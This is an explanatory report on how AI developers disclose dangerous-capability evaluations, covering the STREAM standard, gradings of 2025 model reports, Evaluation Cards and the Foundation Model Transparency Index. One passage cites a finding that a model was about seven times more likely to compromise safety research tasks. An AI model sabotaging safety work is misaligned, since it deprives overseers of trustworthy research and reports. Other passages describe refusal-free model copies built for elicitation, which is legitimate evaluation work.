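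Finally, the company must state whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements about the results. For full credit, it must summarise them and explain how it dealt with them. A confidently written report can hide such disagreements. In STREAM's example, three of eight team members disagreed with how the company interpreted the risk, and one of them wanted a higher rating. Outsiders can't check a claim that everyone agreed, but because it is specific and factual, a former employee or a court could later show it to be false. That would be much harder if the company had said nothing about disagreements.

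### A report entry before and after

Here is an invented entry of the kind a company might publish, about a test like the 200-question virology test described earlier.

> We tested the model on a demanding set of laboratory troubleshooting questions written by experts. It scored 61%, below the level of practising virologists. We conclude that the model gives no meaningful help to would-be bioweapon makers, and our safeguards reduce the risk further.

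To meet the standard, the company would have to write something like this.

> This test concerns a lone attacker with a biology degree who wants to grow a known virus. Such people often get stuck when laboratory work goes wrong, so we test whether the model can work out why a procedure failed. The test doesn't cover manual skill. We used all 200 multiple-choice questions, each with five options and one right answer. Four virologists with PhDs wrote them for a contractor. Two others checked the answers, and we dropped questions they disagreed on. One question of typical difficulty reads: "The cells died within a day of thawing. The log shows [redacted]. What went wrong?" (Answer: "The technician thawed them too slowly.") The released model, with refusal training and content filters on, averaged 61% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 54–68%). It refused about 31 questions per run, which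 we marked as wrong. We didn't try to get around the refusals, because we also tested a copy that we had fine-tuned not to refuse. With the same prompt and no tools, this copy averaged 70% over ten runs (64–76%). With web search, and taking the most common of five answers, it averaged 78% over ten runs (72–84%), our highest score under any condition. The appendix gives the prompts, scaffold, limits, temperature and fine-tuning data. We searched the training data for the questions and found none. Twenty-four virologists with PhDs, whom we recruited through a professional society, averaged 66% (61–71%) on the same questions. They had eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and bonuses for high scores. They spent about two minutes on each question. Before testing, we told a government AI institute that a score below 50%, the average for biology graduates, would be strong evidence that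 the model lacks this ability. The model scored higher, so this test doesn't rule the ability out. We still rate the model below our high-risk level, and released it with its existing filters, mainly because novices with the model completed no more steps in a four-week laboratory study than novices with only the internet. We had also told the institute that a gain of 20 percentage points in that study, together with an above-expert score here, would mean a high-risk rating. The safety team had nine working days to consider the results before release. Two of its seven members thought the study was too short and wanted stronger filters first. The chief executive heard their case and overruled them. We expect better tools to add about five points within six months, which would not change our rating. Our next model may reach the high-risk level.

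The model and the decision have not changed. The 61% in the short entry was accurate, but it was 17 points below the model's best score, which is above the expert average. Even the claim that the released model was below the experts was uncertain, because the two confidence intervals overlap. A critic now also knows that the safety conclusion depends on the four-week study, and that two people on the safety team doubted it.

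### Sensitive details and third-party attestation

A detailed report could help an attacker or ruin the test. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that tests of knowledge about weapons may contain dangerous information and that published answers may end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about elicitation.

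The objection applies to only a few of the 28 criteria. Example questions, elicitation methods and ways around safeguards can be sensitive. The number of runs, the experts' qualifications and the number of days available to interpret the results are very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. SecureBio's published results include the number of questions, the score, the absence of refusals and a comparison with human experts, and a company could safely publish the same information.

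Companies can often meet the sensitive criteria by redacting details. For instance, a company can remove the name of a virus from an example question and still show how hard the question is. Publishing one question out of 200 also does little to contaminate the test. ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset, and perhaps adding synthetic examples. To prevent contamination, it recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training data.

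If redaction isn't enough, the company may withhold the details without losing credit, but its report must confirm that it showed them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body must provide an attestation about them. For example, the body could state that it had read the full elicitation procedure and found that it followed best practice.

This is a sensible answer, but it depends on a reviewer with enough expertise, time and independence. Brundage (2026), in a report on auditing AI companies, finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic funding for this work as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make reviewers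 less dependent on any one company, but still dependent on the industry.

The reviewer also needs enough access to judge the test. Reading a description of the elicitation is a much weaker check than watching the test or repeating it, and the statement "an independent expert reviewed our methods" could describe any of the three. An attestation is useful only if the reviewer lists what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and what they concluded.

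The company also chooses the reviewer. STREAM gives government institutes as an example but sets no test of independence, and it doesn't require a company to disclose that another reviewer declined to endorse its methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets the firms decide when to use them. ISED calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and a similar rule for attestations would be an easy improvement.

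Even a good attestation has the drawback that only one organisation gets to look for mistakes. Reed and colleagues favour detailed public reporting partly because evaluation methods are still immature and a wider group of experts could improve them.

### Limits of the standard

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for a badly designed test. A high grade therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, and a company that advertised it as evidence of safety would be safety-washing.

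Some criteria apply only "where applicable", for instance if there was a problem during the human baseline test. STREAM concedes that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a company has left out something it should have reported under these criteria.

Version 1 is also narrow, covering only one risk domain (chemical and biological weapons) and one method (benchmarks). It is not designed for tests of hacking ability or loss of control. It leaves out red teaming, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do on a task with and without AI.

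STREAM can't be used to grade uplift studies, which is a serious gap because they can come closer to the real danger than a benchmark does. In the invented entry, the company's conclusion rests mainly on such a study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffer from small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

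An appendix to STREAM offers preliminary advice on studies comparing people with and without AI, based on interviews with people who have run them. Participants with AI often use it less effectively than researchers expect, which can make the model look less helpful than it is. Participants without it may see AI-written answers in a search engine or use a chatbot at home, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Companies should therefore report how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, which safeguards were on, and how they checked that participants followed the rules.

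### Later versions and adoption

As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a second version of STREAM, an extension to other risks, or a company that has committed to following it. Reed and colleagues were still using version 1 in October 2025. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, the research institute that hosts STREAM on its website, says only that GovAI researchers "proposed" it.

Other organisations have published overlapping guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. ISED's post, part of a series by members of the same network, lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, its method, the system tested, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

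OpenAI published its own advice, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises it, saying that evaluators increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. This covers much of what STREAM requires on elicitation. But the summary doesn't mention falsification conditions, the time available for interpretation, or internal disagreement, which are the disclosures most likely to embarrass a company.

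## Three company reports from 2025 measured against STREAM

Even the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the companies' tests for chemical and biological weapons risk. Reed and colleagues graded three of them against STREAM in October 2025: the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June, before STREAM appeared in August, so the grades can't show whether the standard changes what companies disclose.

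### How the study worked

The researchers chose one public report on a leading model from each of three companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published nothing about their best model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison. The three reports are therefore probably better than the industry average at the time.

The researchers graded each chemical or biological benchmark in a report separately. Two people graded most benchmarks before the group discussion, but only one person did the initial grading for the Gemini report because of a lack of time.

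They also sent each company's safety team the grades for its own report, invited objections, and considered them before finalizing the grades. They published their reasons along with the grades, so anyone can dispute a particular grade. This is a useful safeguard because all three researchers helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

### Results

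At least one report earned partial or full credit on 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one earned full credit on eight of those 16. No report earned any credit on the other seven. The total is 23, not 28, because some criteria are alternatives to each other.

These totals combine the best grade on each criterion from any test in any report. Individual reports scored much lower, even for their best-reported tests.

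| Report | Best-reported test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on fixing faulty laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP | 5 of 19 |

A company could report one test much better than another. OpenAI fully or partly met only 8 of 22 criteria when reporting its long-form questions about biological threats.

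All three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google reported labelled confidence intervals, but it omitted a human baseline, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included. Readers needed both to tell whether a model had clearly beaten the experts. Each company could have added the missing information by copying a competitor's practice, which Reed and colleagues regard as the easiest way to improve.

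The companies can't borrow from one another's reports to meet the seven criteria that no report met. The study highlights three of these: a sample question, an adequate account of elicitation, and falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. It suggests that companies either hadn't thought of these items or had practical reasons to leave them out.

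The companies had very likely thought of including sample questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) came out in March, a month before the o3 report, and recommended that reports include one example question with any hazardous details redacted. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all founding members of the forum. OpenAI had also published redacted questions of this kind in 2024.

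Companies have better reasons to withhold details about elicitation, but the omission matters because, as the o3 report itself warns, evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Without those details, a reader can't estimate how far the model's real ability might exceed that bound.

### How an answer format hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several options. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers to get any credit. Results for o3 and its predecessor, o1, differed greatly between the two versions.

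| Version | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Find all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. In SecureBio's results, o3 scored nine points higher. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that gap, because with 322 questions the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, even if we treat the two scores as independent.

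A hypothetical example shows why the harder version can separate two models better. Suppose each question lists five possible explanations for a failed experiment, and a model must judge all five correctly to get the question right. If it judges 81% of explanations correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it gets 0.81⁵ = 35% of the questions right. At 85%, it gets 0.85⁵ = 44%, so a four-point improvement in judging single explanations becomes a nine-point improvement on the test.

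In the easier version, the model only has to recognise one correct explanation. Two models that spot the most obvious fault equally often get the same score, even if one is better at finding subtle faults. Guessing also helps more, because a model that picks at random among five options will be right 20% of the time, compared with about 3% if it has to mark each option as right or wrong.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates better models from worse ones. A score of 59% seems low for that, though it could happen if the remaining questions were too hard for both models or had faulty answer keys. OpenAI also used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, and may have prompted the models differently than SecureBio did. The format is still the most likely explanation, but these four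 numbers can't prove it.

Calling this safety-washing would be unfair. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might not distinguish between strong models. It did something similar for ProtocolQA, clearly explaining that it had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

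### What a human baseline changed

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model did somewhat better on each. This shows that Google's models are improving, but not whether any of them is good enough at biology to worry about.

Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with human experts' scores taken from other published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. In Google's original chart, the same results had made the model look like a modest improvement on its predecessor, but with the experts' scores included, it looked roughly as good as an expert on all six tests.

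A score below expert level is a natural reason to rule out a danger, but Google would have struggled to use that argument for any of the six with these results. High scores on such questions don't show that the danger exists, either.

In one of the six comparisons, the virology test, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did. They had to find every correct answer, which makes Gemini look better against them than it should. Even without the virology test, Gemini beat the experts on at least two of the other five.

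The mismatch also shows why STREAM asks companies to describe differences between the human test and the model's test. A company that copied the experts' average from SecureBio's paper into its own report would have given readers a misleading baseline.

### What 33 questions can show

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Reed and colleagues use it to show why a sample question matters. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a vague summary would have counted as a correct answer. Because the test is private, they can't look up the questions as they could for a public test, and have only what the company tells them.

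The number of questions also affects how precise the score is. If a model scored a hypothetical 60% on this test's 33 questions, and the questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 8.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, about 17 points, so the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. With 322 questions, the margin would be about five points.

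If the company had set its threshold of concern at 70%, a score of 60% would look reassuring even though the model's true rate could easily be above the threshold. Comparisons between models are even less certain. If the next model scored 75%, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 22 points, assuming the scores are independent. Comparing the two models question by question might narrow the margin, but only the company has the individual answers.

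Anthropic did disclose the number of questions, so readers can at least do this calculation themselves. It will tend to understate the uncertainty if several questions concern the same pathogen or step, because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

### Reports since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 model report. Other reviews and the reports themselves suggest that companies now disclose more about elicitation and publish a few more thresholds, but there is no sign that publishing sample questions has become normal.

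The closest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. For risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. The grades cover both what companies test and what they disclose, and each panellist chose how to weight the items, so a C+ can't be compared with a STREAM score. The index also warns that companies risk being accused of safety-washing when they promote their products as safer than competitors', because the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

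The evidence behind the grades is more useful here. For example, it shows that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes baselines from 19 people with PhDs on the 108 ProtocolQA questions and from 12 on another troubleshooting test. Google's reporting is harder to assess because the report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier document on Gemini 3 Pro for many details. The Future of Life Institute counted those details, although they would not count under STREAM.

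Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all describe eliciting capabilities by giving models tools, allowing several attempts and testing versions that refuse less. Meta, for instance, sampled up to ten answers per task on one set of high-risk questions. The index records which techniques a company mentions, but not whether an outsider could repeat the test.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's report. Some depend on internal software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The analysis covers benchmarks in general, not only those on weapons, and found similar limits in reports from OpenAI and Google.

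OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), about a specialist biology model, shows mixed progress on the other two neglected items. It gives thresholds of concern for two tests. The first is getting 50% correct when identifying which designed proteins will bind to their target. OpenAI justifies this threshold by noting that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project. The second is beating a freely available program in 80% of attempts at designing DNA sequences, and the model fell well short of it. But the report doesn't explain what combination of results would have raised the model from OpenAI's "High" capability level to "Critical", and it describes its questions but includes no examples.

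In this report, OpenAI also replaced the single-answer virology questions with a version in which several answers may be correct. In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off, and the models exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests. Once models outperform experts, a company can no longer use such tests to rule out a danger, even with a better format and a human baseline. It is therefore even more important for readers to know what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

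More detail doesn't guarantee a fair impression either. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 includes a finding by the UK government's AI institute that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows is that the report mentions such setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A checklist that covered only whether the result was in the report would give Anthropic credit for including it.

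## Evaluation Cards: what is missing from thousands of published results

Grading a report against STREAM takes several experts, so they can cover only a few reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that checks published results automatically, but in much less depth. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Nearly all of the results lack basic information about how the testers ran the test. The site provides less information about the test questions, which can matter more than how the test was run.

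### How the four signals work

Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed people who run or use evaluations (the paper gives both 10 and 12 as the number). They used these to build a long reporting framework, then reduced it to 28 fields that software can mostly fill from public sources. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a community database, and a language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from papers and dataset pages.

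The site then computes four signals.

| Signal | Calculation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if its record lacks the temperature or the limit on answer length. Tests of agents also need the test software, plan and limits. | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one item |
| Documentation completeness | Averages the 28 fields for each benchmark. A field with two of its four parts filled counts as 0.5. | The median benchmark scores 10.7% |
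| Provenance and risk | Shows who reported a score, whether anyone else did, and which risks the benchmark carries | 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs have results from only one party |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations (51.9%) exceed that threshold |

Developers documented their settings worse than outsiders did. For the 180 model–benchmark pairs where the database had results from both, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may come from how the database collects and scores records. A setting counts as missing if it isn't in the record, even if the company published it in a PDF, and the database can import records directly from the test software that many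 outsiders use.

When only one party reports a result, it is often an outsider. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, outsiders alone reported scores for 383 of 401 models, developers alone for six, and both for 12. Results that come only from developers are most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low safety figure doesn't show that outsiders check almost every safety claim, because the database holds only what people have contributed or software has collected, and may not include a company's private weapons tests.

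The low median completeness score of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, largely reflects the site's own coverage. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the drafted descriptions. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A developer could use a high completeness score, like a high STREAM grade, for safety-washing, so Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks.

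Some organisations report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. One source gave the model QwQ-32B 76.4% on MMLU-Pro and another gave it 12.0%. But the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 30-question test two answers change the score by 6.7 points. The software can also confuse one benchmark with another. When Reuel and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 benchmark names, the software had matched 77.4% of them correctly.

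### Two scores under one name

Even results correctly matched by benchmark name may not be comparable. Suppose two companies report results on "RefusalBench", a hypothetical test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Version 1 has 400 plain requests and 100 disguised ones. Version 2 has 100 plain requests and 400 disguised ones, because plain requests had become too easy.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Version | Reported score |
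|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 1 | 90.4% |
| B | 99% | 70% | 2 | 75.8% |

Model B is better than model A at refusing both kinds of request, yet it scores almost 15 points lower. On version 1 it would have scored 93.2%. The maker of model A could advertise a large safety lead using only accurate numbers.

Evaluation Cards can help here by recording more detail about each score: the benchmark's family and collection, the benchmark itself, the split (a part of the dataset) and the metric. For example, "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" would be recorded as 99.4% accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as run by the firm Artificial Analysis. With the version and split on record, a reader could see that models A and B were scored on different tests. The comparability signal would not flag the difference, though, because it only compares scores for the same model.

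### What readers need to know about a dataset

Readers need to know where the questions came from and when they were written, because correct answers can change. ISED gives the example of a question about the current Prime Minister of Canada. Readers also need to know the exact version of the question set and which split the developer used, since a score will be too high if the developer adjusted its prompts on the same questions it reports results for. And they need to know who had access to the questions and answers, above all whether the developer did.

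The quality of test items is harder to see from outside. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

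That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are perfect. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The benchmark was also contaminated. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems for up to 15 turns. All three recalled details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID.

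OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. Some had tests so lax that incomplete solutions passed.

These are coding tests, but OpenAI says such results inform its safety decisions. When a test marks correct answers wrong, a model looks less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. On a weapons test, this error is at least cautious, because it overstates the danger. On a refusal test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, since the model may have learned to refuse exactly those requests.

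None of the 28 fields in Evaluation Cards is for contamination. The site records it only as free text under limitations, so a benchmark can get a full completeness score with no information about contamination. Reuel and colleagues call adding a dedicated field their most consequential near-term extension.

### Disclosing part of a private dataset

A few sample questions show readers what a private test is like, but they don't show that the rest are as good, because the company can pick its best questions as samples.

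The company can also publish a hash of the dataset before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file; it changes if the file changes, but doesn't reveal the file's contents. If the company later shows the questions to a reviewer, the reviewer can confirm that they are the original ones. The hash isn't evidence that the questions are good or that the published score came from them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes to address the second problem with a cryptographic proof that ties a score to a dataset's hash while keeping the dataset secret.

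*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses hashes to stop a company from picking its best questions to reveal. The company registers a hash of every question with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public source of random numbers that no single party controls determines which questions the company must reveal.

Suppose the 200-question virology test from earlier contains 20 faulty questions and the company must reveal 20 of the 200 questions at random. The chance that the sample contains no faulty questions is C(180, 20)/C(200, 20), or about 11%, where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* questions from *n*. Reviewers would therefore see at least one faulty question about 89% of the time. If only two questions were faulty, they would see at least one about 19% of the time, so the method is good at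 exposing widespread problems but poor at finding a few faulty questions.

A dishonest company could register the same dataset repeatedly and publish only the luckiest draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 questions are bad and the sample covers 10%, five hidden attempts raise the company's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. Their protocol counters this by accepting only one registration under a name that the company and its auditors agree on in advance. It still can't show that the company registered the right dataset or that it left nothing out.

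A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of their training data, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on them. *AgentFairBench*, a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same string in its public files and in every private question. According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), a model that reproduces the string may have trained on the public files, but if its developer never had access to those, the private questions have leaked. Outsiders can rarely establish what a developer had access to, so separate strings for the public and private parts would be more informative. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have trained on the questions, since someone could have copied or reworded them without it.

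Finally, the company can let selected outsiders see the whole dataset, though everyone else then has to trust those outsiders, as with any third-party attestation. ISED suggests that independent bodies compare a model's scores on the public and private parts of a dataset. If the two parts are equally hard, a model that scores 85% on the public part and 70% on the private part was probably trained on the public questions.

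### Unpublished results and unreleased versions

Evaluation Cards can't show how many tests companies run and never publish. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the site, treats an empty field as "a claim not made" and does not fill it with an estimate. This is a sensible rule for a database, but a field could still be empty because a company withheld an unfavourable result or because nobody entered a published score.

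Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a company tests eight versions of a model during training, each on 100 harmful requests, and every version has a true refusal rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of three percentage points, so if the results are independent, the best of the eight will be about 94% on average. Publishing only this score makes the model look safer than it is, and the company may release a different version.

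The long framework includes questions on whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one. A company could answer both in two sentences: "We ran this test on eight versions. The score is for the version we released."

Pre-registration would also help, because outsiders could see which planned results were never published, as they can with registered clinical trials. The site has a field for a link to a pre-registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

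Dropping a benchmark can raise the same suspicion. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified when progress on it had slowed, which could have looked convenient, but it published its reasons with examples so readers can judge them.

### Other reporting schemes

Despite its similar name, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter form, based on a review of 68 papers. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark with its metric, prompting method and score, and any outside risk assessment. When Dhar and colleagues tried to fill it in for three models, they found little on safety. They found no specific safety evaluations for Qwen3-4B. The developer of OLMo 2 had published one average over six safety datasets, which could hide a poor result on any of them. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review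 but gave no concrete findings.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automated the grading. Its software searches the web for documentation on each topic, and three language models vote on whether it is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the score. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

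xAI was among the highest scorers, at around 80%, although the Future of Life Institute's panel later gave it a D− for risk assessment. The two exercises cover different periods and ask different questions, but the contrast is a reminder that thorough documentation doesn't mean good testing.

ISED's guidance, which has no score, mainly adds a distinction between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For instance, evaluators could share a successful jailbreak method with the developer and a government institute, but give the public only a general description.

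Under all four schemes, developers would identify the model and the tests behind a claim. Evaluation Cards, EvalCards and ISED's guidance also cover the settings or prompts. The four schemes differ most on the dataset. ISED asks for a detailed description of it, whereas the EvalCards form and the Atlas have no field for its version, split or contamination.

Developers are more likely to complete a short list. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have rarely taken up long forms that they must fill in by hand. But a list limited to the model, benchmark, metric and prompt would omit the share of faulty questions, the contamination checks and the number of unpublished runs. Developers have the least incentive to volunteer these, and software can't find them if nobody publishes them. By November 2026, the Evaluation Cards site had moved a little way towards including them, by adding the test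 set and the number of attempts to its list of settings for developers to disclose.

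## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the effect of public scoring

Evaluation Cards records what developers have published, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to get them to publish more. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT. The Index's founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), states its aim openly. Researchers at Stanford and other US universities have scored AI companies in three editions. The 2024 scoring prompted companies to disclose new information, but some of it was easy to provide, and one company didn't disclose some of the rest for its next model.

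### How the index scores developers

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In 2025, 34 covered the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then resolve their disagreements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions.

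Companies earn points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. They must state it explicitly, even if they think it obvious. Only public information counts, so a confidential report to a regulator earns no points. All points are equal, so a developer gets as much credit for stating how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk evaluations when it releases the model.

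The team sends each company its draft scores, and the company can object or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A score therefore partly measures how much work a company put into the exercise.

### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
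|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Index team |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | 9 kept, 36 changed, 55 new | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six |

The 2025 average is often reported as 40. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a 2026 edition.

The rise in 2024 is fairly easy to explain because the questions stayed the same. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the overall gain of 21, so the change in which companies were scored made little difference. The change of method had a large effect because companies could now include unpublished information in their reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calculates that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average. The rest may come from information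 that companies had published in the meantime or that the 2023 search had missed. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 with the same model, so its gain came entirely from better documentation.

Stanford's AI institute announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Transparency probably did decline, but the 17-point drop in the average score overstates the decline. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average published score fell six points, from 55.3 in 2024 to 49.2 in 2025. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

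Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports. Among the seven that wrote one in both years, the average score fell by only two points, from 56 to 54. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16, while every other company lost points. The median of the nine companies fell from 55 to 41.

Harder questions explain some of the fall in scores. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a loose description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other questions became easier. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. Nobody has scored the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 questions, so the scores can't show how much of the remaining fall reflects a change in practice.

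Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing the size of its training data and that OpenAI had stopped naming its computing provider. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 releases of downloadable models, which avoids the problem of changing questions. All 24 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. When each release was compared with the next in its family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Developers lost 38 points and gained 28, a net loss of less than half a point per release. Disclosure about pretraining seems to be getting worse, but slowly. The study doesn't cover safety testing or closed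 models.

A stable total can also hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the same developer, both scored 17, but OLMo 3, the newer model, gained three points and lost three others.

### Safety evaluation compared with data and compute

A company's total score is a poor guide to how well it reports safety tests. The table regroups the 2025 results for eight of the 13 companies. The third column covers the indicators on capabilities, risks and mitigations (measures to reduce risks), and the last covers those on training data and computing power.

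| Company | Total (of 100) | Capabilities, risks and mitigations (of 14) | Data and compute (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 26 |
| Writer | 72 | 6 | 18 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 9 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 40.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

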